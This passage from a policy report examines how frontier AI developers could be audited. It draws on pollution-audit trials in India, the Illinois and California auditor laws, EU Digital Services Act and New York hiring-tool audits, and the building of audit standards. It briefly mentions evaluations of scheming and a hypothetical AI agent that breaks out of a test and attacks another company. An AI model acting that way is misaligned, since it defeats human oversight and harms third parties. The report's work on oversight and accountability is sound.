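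The contract could require the invented developer to tell the auditor within five working days about any event in the table. The auditor could then mark the report as current, under review or lapsed on a public web page. Brundage and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement, with periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

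### Preventing a narrow conclusion from sounding like a guarantee

Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an audit covers and what it actually covers. This gap could easily be very wide in AI. After a favourable report, the invented developer might announce that "independent auditors have confirmed our models are safe", when the auditor confirmed only that the tests and the sign-off came before each release.

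An accurate quotation from METR's October review could still mislead. Anthropic could truthfully say that METR's best guess was that the risk was low. But METR's main reason was the models' limited capabilities, which suggests more caution about the next, more capable model. A reader who isn't told that reason might assume the next model is low-risk too.

"Report on compliance with a release commitment" is a better title than "AI safety audit". The most important exclusion should come directly after the conclusion, where readers are less likely to miss it. For the invented developer, the auditor could write: "We did not assess whether the tests were adequate or whether the released models were safe."

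The contract should also require the company to get the auditor's approval before quoting the report in advertising, and allow the auditor to correct misleading quotations publicly. Before publication, the auditor could give the report's first page to someone outside the project and ask them whether the company's models are safe. If the person answers yes, the auditor should rewrite the page.

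## Choosing an auditor who is independent and competent

An auditor who wanted to please a retailer could not easily skip the year-end stock count, because any other auditor would notice. Frontier AI audits have no accepted list of steps, so the auditor decides which models to examine closely, how hard to push them in a test and how serious a deviation has to be to matter. A slight bias in each decision could produce a clean report that contains no false statements. At the invented developer, for example, counting only new models and changed weights as releases would have removed 180 of the 240 releases from the audit.

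Even an honest auditor who hopes for another contract next year may find the developer's preferred definition more reasonable. Independence therefore matters more when the auditor also designs the tests.

### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from industrial pollution audits in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

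On paper, the system had good safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

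The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

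Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered repeat measurements at a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

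Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. They also reported higher pollution, even when the researchers compared the same audit firms under both sets of rules. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of their particle readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

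### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, auditors had to be qualified, faced limits on repeat work and could lose their certificates, but these safeguards did not produce honest reports while the client chose and paid the auditor. The new AI laws rely mostly on similar safeguards, so they may fail in the same way.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which one helped most. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, random checks give weak incentives to an auditor who still needs a reputation for leniency to win work. An AI developer that adopted only the flat fee should not expect a similar improvement.

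Checking the auditor's work is probably the easiest part of pollution auditing to copy. A second team could choose a fifth of the auditor's files at random and compare digital fingerprints, sign-off times and test scores. But much of an AI audit has no standard method like the one for pollution readings. Two good auditors might disagree about whether human oversight was "meaningful", so paying them to agree with a second team could reward conventional answers over correct ones. An accuracy bonus should cover only facts that competent people would record the same way.

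Random assignment would be harder because it needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but frontier AI has only a handful of experienced evaluators, and several have already worked with the companies they would examine.

Honest reports also need consequences. In the year before the trial, the Gujarat regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. The attorney general can seek penalties under the Illinois Act, but a developer that gets a bad report under the voluntary White House accord may face only embarrassment. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

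### The rules in Illinois and California

From 1 January 2029, California's new law on AI auditors will bar anyone from offering or carrying out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). This means an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. California does not require developers to have such an audit (law-firm summary on Mondaq). In September 2026 the governor ordered the state to open the register in 2027, ahead of the statutory deadline.

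The table compares these rules with section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act.

| Subject | Illinois Act | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Neither the developer nor the auditor may have one in the other | The auditor may have no financial, business, employment or other interest likely to impair independence |
| Pay tied to results | The developer may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results | No express ban |
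| The auditor's own work | No express rule | The auditor may not evaluate anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated |
| Former staff of the developer | No express rule | People with material responsibility for the subject must wait 12 months after leaving before they audit it |
| Jobs with the developer | No express rule | Team members may not seek or accept one while taking part in the audit |
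| Competence | The auditor must demonstrate it, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety | The team must collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills |
| Disclosure | The report names the team, its conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them | No specific duty to list conflicts in the report |

Both states let the developer choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire it. Illinois bans pay that depends on the audit's result, which rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor can still hope that a clean report will get it rehired.

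The Illinois Act does not expressly stop a consultancy from designing a developer's release process and then auditing it. The consulting contract might count as a financial interest, but the Act does not define the term. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to follow ethics rules that restrict such work, which is another reason to name the standard in the audit contract.

California's law has different gaps. Its general ban on conflicting interests probably covers a bonus for a favourable result, but an express ban would be clearer. An earlier version of the bill, in ETO's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, would have barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such waiting period. However, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among the protocols for its own outside assessors.

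The 12-month bar on former staff is also fairly narrow. It covers only people who had a material role in the subject of the audit, so a former biology tester could audit the company's server security straight away. Former employees may also still own shares, because people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their equity until later (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). California's rule on financial interests should apply to those shares. In Illinois it is less clear whether one team member's shares count as the audit firm's interest, though the report would have to disclose them as a conflict.

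Licensed accountants satisfy all of California's independence and competence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. This avoids duplication, but neither state requires any auditor to pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience in AI auditing.

The parties can fill some of these gaps by contract. A single three-year term with no renewal would give the auditor little reason to please the developer, especially if the contract barred the developer from ending the term early over a finding. Team members could also agree not to work for the developer for a year after the audit.

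### Who should pay

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits and credit ratings. This can raise plenty of money, and the cost falls on the company that creates the risk. But the auditor may worry about losing work if its report is unfavourable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described that worry to CNBC (2026): "Is my business going to dry up?"

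Anthropic is paying directly for staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic justified this by saying the work is urgent, and acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. It would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would both choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the leading companies in 2025. Even $10 million is about ten times the minimum estimate for an AAL-2 audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set eligibility rules for assessors, and rotate the assessors assigned to each company.

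Of the proposals, this is the closest to the Gujarat design, but it depends on who controls the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a company could threaten to stop paying after a harsh report. Illinois also requires the developer itself to hire its auditor, so the developer would have to agree to hire whoever the fund chose. The fund could probably pay a bonus for accuracy without breaching the Illinois ban, since the bonus would not depend on whether the conclusion was favourable.

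An auditor funded by philanthropy doesn't need to charge the client, but Koivula and Tlaie consider such funding too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors may also have strong opinions about AI or own shares in AI companies, so auditors should publish a list of their main funders. California will require its designated independent verification organisations to report each year on funding sources relevant to their independence.

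An unpaid auditor still needs the developer's cooperation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will take no payment for its six-week assessment, although OpenAI will supply the computing, devices and workspace. OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is a sensible term for any auditor to copy. But the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI employees use, so the public could miss the most worrying findings.

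A pooled fund looks like the best long-term choice, but developers will probably have to pay for the first Illinois audits themselves. They could reduce the conflict of interest by agreeing in advance to a fixed fee that covers all the planned tests, and by having independent board members choose the auditor instead of the managers responsible for releases.

### Who could do the work in late 2026

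The supply of auditors is growing quickly from a very small base. METR, which a former OpenAI researcher founded in 2022, had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it in 2024. By October 2026 it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, but it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Finding and training people is therefore a more immediate problem for METR than money.

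Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI before agreeing to its current assessment there. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming. California's rule on auditing one's own work would probably not disqualify Apollo, because testing a method is different from designing it, but readers should still know about the collaboration.

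Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, has a more obvious conflict. Its agreement with OpenAI includes debugging training runs and improving alignment, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. Another organisation should audit the training that Goodfire helped to improve, even though Goodfire's help may well make the models safer.

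Commercial evaluators are also expanding. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Accounting and consulting firms have far more people and long experience of assurance, but few have examined a frontier model. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the field was "not robust enough right now".

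When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it took no payment from OpenAI, so a fee could not influence its findings. But OpenAI controlled access to its offices. Mother Jones reported that METR's team at first had only two days on site and that OpenAI later invited it back twice.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's report on the attack. OpenAI told CNBC that they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed the two researchers' characterisation and said it remained committed to working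 with outside assessors.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company can have good reasons to discipline someone for mishandling secrets, even if the person was talking to an evaluator. But whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to auditors, because few people will risk their jobs when the rule is unclear.

Auditors should ask the developer to tell all staff in writing what they may share, how to share it securely, and that it will not punish them for following those instructions. AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees who report the firm's misconduct, but it does not protect a developer's employees who speak to the auditor.

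### How a lead auditor answers for specialists

Few teams have all the skills needed for a full audit. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels. Auditing a model requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce, and special equipment for running tests. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, draws mostly on ordinary IT and security auditing. Auditing governance relies on established methods and needs few technical tools. An accounting firm could therefore do much of the work on systems and governance, while an evaluation group tests the models.

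One person still has to take responsibility for the result. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and certify the results, including those from specialists.

Suppose a biologist concludes that a model cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus. The lead auditor does not need to repeat the experiment, but should ask what result would have changed the biologist's mind, whether the test could have produced that result, and whether the biologist has recently worked for the developer. A second biologist could mark some of the model's answers without seeing the first biologist's marks. If the two disagree, the lead auditor has to resolve the disagreement or report it, rather than choose the more convenient opinion.

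The same responsibility should apply to AI tools, including the agents that METR's investigators used at OpenAI. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An auditor who uses such tools should check a random sample of their work against the original records. The auditor would also be wise not to use the developer's model to analyse evidence about that model.

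### Internal audit

Gomez and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that a developer's internal audit team report directly to the board, which would approve the team's work plan. Reporting to the board gives the team some protection from the managers it examines. Gomez and colleagues also cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, an internal team could check releases that a yearly outside audit would reach months late.

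The developer could employ the whole audit team, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine the two. Employees can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak than an outside firm, but they may find it harder to criticise their colleagues. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary and can limit what each of them sees. They acknowledge that independence may still be difficult to preserve in a fast-moving company controlled by its founder.

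Under ISAE 3000, the outside auditor may sometimes use the internal team's work, but only after evaluating whether the team's position in the company supports its objectivity, whether its members are competent, whether they work in a systematic and disciplined way, and whether the work is adequate for the purpose. The auditor should then repeat some of the tests. For instance, if the internal team checked the invented developer's sign-offs every month, the auditor could re-examine a random selection of the same files and spend the time saved on the new models and the overrides.

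The outside auditor remains fully responsible for the conclusion, so it should make the important judgements itself, including whether a deviation is material. If the head of internal audit reports to the head of product or earns a bonus when a model launches on time, the outside auditor should treat the internal audit team's findings as leads and run its own tests.

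## What happened when audits were required before methods were settled

Even an independent and competent auditor has a problem if nobody has agreed on how to do the audit. Two laws have already put auditors of algorithms in that position. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of the largest online platforms and leaves most of the method to the auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers choose job candidates, and the city prescribes the main calculation.

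### The European rules

The DSA requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors check some precise duties, such as keeping the documents behind a risk assessment for at least three years, and some very broad ones. Article 34 requires companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and children, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks.

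The European Commission published its detailed rules for auditors, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), in February 2024, after the first audit year had begun. The regulation requires reasonable assurance on every duty. Before testing anything, the auditor has to analyse the inherent, control and detection risks for each duty, set a materiality threshold in words or numbers, and describe the planned tests. The audit report must explain any later changes to the plan, justify the sample sizes, and include the audit contract as an annex.

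A frontier AI auditor could copy most of these requirements, but they are an audit standard rather than an audit programme. The regulation requires auditors to analyse whether a company's measures against systemic risk are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" but doesn't give them a way to measure effectiveness. Auditors have to test algorithms only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider the tests necessary. They also base their criteria on information from the company, including its own benchmarks.

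For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### Two rounds of results

The companies published the first audit reports, on 19 services, in late 2024. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Seventeen of the reports followed ISAE 3000. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found it unclear which standard the auditors of X and Wikimedia had used.

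The table compares that round with the second. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, but KPMG audited some of these services, so it isn't a neutral judge of the audits' quality.

| | First round (2024), 19 services | Second round (2025), 23 services |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
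| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions do little to help readers compare companies, because a service that fails one duty gets the same result as one that fails twenty. Illinois auditors could cause the same problem if they state only whether a developer "substantially complied", so they should also give a conclusion on each duty.

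The increase in positive conclusions may be real, since KPMG found that most companies had a general process for assessing risk by the second year. But the percentages for individual duties add up to 100% in each round, so they apparently leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. In the first round, auditors declined to conclude on several duties at 9 of the 19 services. The second round also included four new services.

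Auditors found precise duties much easier to assess. In the second round, 87% of services got a positive conclusion on keeping their risk documents. Only 30% got a positive conclusion on reducing systemic risks, while 43% got a positive conclusion with comments and 17% got no conclusion.

Most of the failures in the first round had ordinary causes. KPMG lists missing IT controls, incomplete records and notices that staff processed late. For about 80% of the duties, auditors tested compliance directly, either on its own or alongside tests of the company's controls, probably because many of the controls were immature. Auditors of frontier developers should expect something similar in their first year and allow time for it.

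### Who decides what a vague duty means

The auditors mostly left the interpretation of vague duties to the companies. When EY audited Facebook, it used the text of the DSA and any definitions Meta had supplied as its criteria. Under its contract with Meta, EY was to give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found no case in which EY explained why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

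An auditor who accepts a company's definitions without question can miss problems. For example, very large platforms must offer users the option of recommendations not based on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram offered this option but did not keep it switched on. EY did not mention this as a problem, and Holznagel suspects that EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

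The audits did make some of the companies' definitions public. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and the audits showed that Facebook set the threshold at seven infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. Even a cautious Illinois audit would be useful if it revealed how a developer defines a "substantially modified" model, because outsiders could then challenge the definition.

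On systemic risk, auditors usually checked the company's process, not whether its conclusions were right. Companies must assess risks before they introduce a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer policies on when to carry out this assessment. As Albert points out, they did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed, which would have meant proposing a threshold for "critical".

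EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. Holznagel calls this a "white flag". The omission is serious because recommendation algorithms are among the main sources of the risks the audit was supposed to cover.

The auditors had some excuse for their caution. There were no settled benchmarks for systemic risk, and KPMG found many of the companies' own benchmarks too ambiguous to test. A Commission official told the regulatory news service MLex that the auditors had done the first round "diligently" and that it was largely a success. The official also saw a "loose" industry standard emerging.

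But FTI Consulting, which audited X, showed that an auditor could go further. For example, it used specific readability tests to decide whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and disclosed the benchmark. X and everyone else could then dispute that benchmark, though it didn't settle what "clear" means in law.

### Auditing a company under investigation

The auditors were most cautious when the Commission was already investigating a company. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its first Facebook audit, explaining that the Commission might have important evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to give no conclusion in many such cases.

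Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps, especially since EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Because of the gaps, readers got no independent conclusion on some of the duties that most concerned the regulator.

FTI did give conclusions on duties under investigation, and two of its conclusions on X's handling of systemic risk were negative. For instance, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but never gave FTI a copy. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then replaced FTI with BDO. Changing auditors can be justified, and some EU rules for other audits require it, but BDO belonged to the European Contact Group and predictably gave no conclusions on the duties under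 investigation. In December 2025, soon after BDO's report, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties it had been investigating since 2023.

BDO and EY also treated the investigations differently in their overall opinions. KPMG found that every conclusion BDO did reach on X was positive or positive with comments, but that BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. For the same reason, EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

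Auditors did much the same in the third round, although some of the reports were still unpublished at the start of December 2026. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein because of open investigations (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). The Commission has begun evaluating the DSA and hopes to finish by November 2027. The topics listed in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) do not include audits.

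The same thing could happen in Illinois if the attorney general investigated a developer during an audit. The state or the audit contract could require the auditor to reach a conclusion from the evidence it has and warn that investigators may know more.

OpenAI will soon be subject to the European rules as well. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine, with the extra duties due by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Under the regulation, the auditor must finish the first report within a year of that date, about when the Illinois duty begins. The audit will cover risks such as harm to minors and elections, but it may not cover everything people do with ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that ordinary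 chat could count as a system related to search, but the question is unsettled.

### New York's fixed calculation

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool, such as software that scores CVs, unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

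For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The auditor does this at least for sex and for race or ethnicity. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool without breaking it.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a statistical analysis of the rule, shows why this can miss bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so their ratio is 1.0. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no women are interviewed. The analysis found that the measure could also fail on real recruitment data.

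Even with a fixed formula, auditors had to make important decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city did not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor should get access to the tool, or how to interpret the evidence. An audit of the tool alone would miss a recruiter who regularly ignored its recommendations of older women. Some auditors went beyond the formula. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria that add the employer's governance and risk assessment to the required calculation.

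### Few published audits and weak enforcement

The narrow formula was only part of the problem, as few employers appeared to post audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

This does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law, because some may not have used a tool the law covers. The journalist Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless", told the human resources association SHRM that employers had wide discretion over compliance. An employer that decides its software falls outside the law publishes nothing, so job applicants cannot tell from its website whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

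*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and reached a similarly negative conclusion. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers decided for themselves what it meant in practice. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the public audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total, and reported extensive difficulty identifying them.

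The city's enforcement agency did little to make up for these problems. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has promised to improve.

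### What the two laws suggest for frontier AI

The European audits covered far more than the New York ones, but auditors often avoided the hardest judgements. New York's formula made results easier to compare, but a system could have a good ratio and still be seriously biased. This experience supports using fixed methods to check simple facts about frontier AI, such as whether a test finished before release. Deciding whether a safeguard is adequate takes more judgement, and the auditor should have to explain how it interpreted the question. Any fixed calculation should be a minimum that auditors can add to.

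The two laws differ in more than whether they fix the audit method. The Commission names each company that must have an audit, whereas New York employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. This difference probably explains much of the gap in published reports, and the gap would have existed even with a better formula.

This problem should be smaller in frontier AI because it has so few developers. If a developer failed to publish an Illinois audit, journalists and the attorney general would probably notice. But a developer could still decide that many of its model changes don't count as releases, and the missing tests would be as hard to spot as New York's missing audits.

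The small number of developers also makes it riskier for an auditor to lose a client. After X replaced FTI, more than 20 other services still needed DSA audits. FTI continued to find work after its report on X, and in the third round it criticised both Pornhub's protection of minors and AliExpress's safeguards against illegal products. An AI evaluator that loses one frontier developer has far fewer other potential clients.

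The two laws also cover many events common enough to count. A hiring tool may score thousands of candidates, and a large platform handles enough complaints for an auditor to measure how many it answered late. An auditor of a frontier AI system could count missed sign-offs in the same way, but has no comparable rate for catastrophes.

Frequent changes make a yearly audit less useful too. New York lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, during which the invented developer would make 240 releases. The DSA partly deals with this by requiring a new risk assessment before a company introduces certain features, and an AI law could do the same for models. But the first European audits suggest that someone outside the company would have to define which changes count.

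## Turning practice into an accepted standard

Two auditors of the same developer could both follow ISAE 3000, work carefully and still disagree about which model changes count as releases. An accepted standard would settle such questions before the audit starts. Auditors would not have to negotiate each point with the client, and readers would no longer need to judge whether an unfamiliar method made sense.

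A standard usually gains acceptance through a body with authority, drafts that outsiders can criticise, trials on real audits, regular inspection of auditors' work, and revision when something goes wrong. The order can vary, and some well-known standards were widely used before all of these were in place.

### How other audit standards became accepted

Many software companies now show customers a SOC 2 report as evidence of good security. SOC 2 grew out of the misuse of an older standard, SAS 70, which the AICPA issued in 1992 for suppliers such as payroll bureaus. An auditor examined the supplier's controls once, and its customers' auditors could all use the report when checking the customers' accounts. The supplier chose its own control objectives.

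Suppliers later began to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although SAS 70 involved no certificate and dealt with financial reporting, not security. Many customers accepted SAS 70 reports that had little bearing on what they wanted to know. In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with separate reports. SOC 1 kept the original purpose, while SOC 2 covered security and related subjects under published AICPA criteria. Customers made SOC 2 common by asking for it in contracts. Frontier AI customers could also end up accepting reports of little relevance if they start asking for "an AI audit" before anyone has agreed on the criteria.

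Until 2002, the American accounting profession wrote its own standards for auditing public companies, and the large firms reviewed each other. In January 2002, a month after the energy company Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced a clean peer review from Deloitte. Congress responded to the Enron scandal that summer by creating the PCAOB, with the power to write standards, inspect audit firms and punish them. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has to approve its standards.

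The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board adopted the auditing profession's existing standards in 2003 as a temporary measure, then replaced them over the following years. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2023, its staff found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits they examined. The staff choose many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the audits failed even though the firms had detailed standards and decades of experience, and without the inspections few outsiders would have known about the failures.

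The IAASB's standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, shows roughly how long the ordinary process takes. The IAASB published a draft in August 2023, took comments until December, and approved the final text in September 2024. The standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, more than three years after the draft, even though the IAASB could build on ISAE 3000 and auditors already had experience with sustainability reports. At the same pace, a complete draft standard for frontier AI published in January 2027 would apply from about May 2030, more than two years after the Illinois audit duty begins.

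### From single engagements to a standard

Auditors could start laying the groundwork for a standard now, without waiting for a standard-setting body. The easiest step is for each auditor to publish the written scope, agreed definitions and list of risk factors from its contracts. While most of these contracts stay confidential, each new auditor has to work out good terms almost from scratch. But a published risk list could help attackers, so the auditor should withhold details of any weakness the developer has not yet fixed.

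The next step is to have several auditors examine the same developer. OpenAI has four outside assessors, but they are mostly examining different questions. Apollo's work on whether training encouraged subversion may overlap with METR's on OpenAI's largest training run, and their findings there would be worth comparing. A proper comparison needs two teams to test the same claim over the same period without discussing it, which roughly doubles the developer's work. Giving the second team the first team's evidence and asking it to reach its own conclusion would take less work, but would test the auditors' judgement and not their ability to find evidence.

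Someone then has to choose which procedures to keep. It is better to keep those that found a problem, or would have found one discovered later, than those that are most popular. Several of the European platform auditors, for example, shared the practice of giving no conclusion on matters under investigation. Each procedure should be documented with the risk it addresses, the evidence it needs and the ways it is known to fail. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors, which could supply much of the evidence for choosing procedures.

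#### Testing whether two teams agree

Before anyone adopts the procedures, two teams should try them on the same records. Suppose each team reads the same 60 of the invented developer's 240 release files and marks every release it thinks broke the commitment. Each team marks five releases, but only two releases are on both lists.

The teams agree on 54 of the 60 files, or 90%, which sounds good. But most of that agreement is about files with nothing obviously wrong in them. Of the eight releases that at least one team marked, they agree on only two. Statisticians often use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two teams would reach by chance:

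**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Two teams that each marked five files at random would agree about 84.7% of the time, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.847) ÷ (1 − 0.847), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With a result this low, the procedures aren't ready. The teams should review the six disputed files together to find out whether the instructions were unclear or one team had missed something.

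Two teams can also agree and both be wrong. To check for this, the organisers could plant faults in copies of the files, such as a sign-off dated after the release or a fingerprint from an older model. If both teams found only three of ten planted faults, the procedures would need work however well the teams agreed.

#### Revising after incidents

A standard-setting body can learn from failures only if it hears about them. California's current law requires developers to report incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If an AI agent broke out of a test and attacked another company without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, although auditors could learn a great deal from the incident.

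After a serious incident, the body should ask whether an audit had covered the system involved and, if so, which procedure should have caught the problem. If the auditor skipped a step that was already in the standard, the body should discipline the auditor and leave the standard unchanged. Adding a new step after every incident would soon make the checklist very long.

### California's register and its verifiers

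Many people now want standards for this work. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting them in September 2026, and that nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. There is much less agreement on who should write the standards.

California has gone furthest in setting rules for auditors, but neither of its two new laws contains an audit standard. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. To register, an auditor must list the California laws it audits against and any accreditations it holds. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of ISO, NIST and national auditing bodies, according to Mondaq. Two firms could therefore register with very different procedures. Each audit report must describe the audit's scope, results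 and limitations, and measures to fix any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

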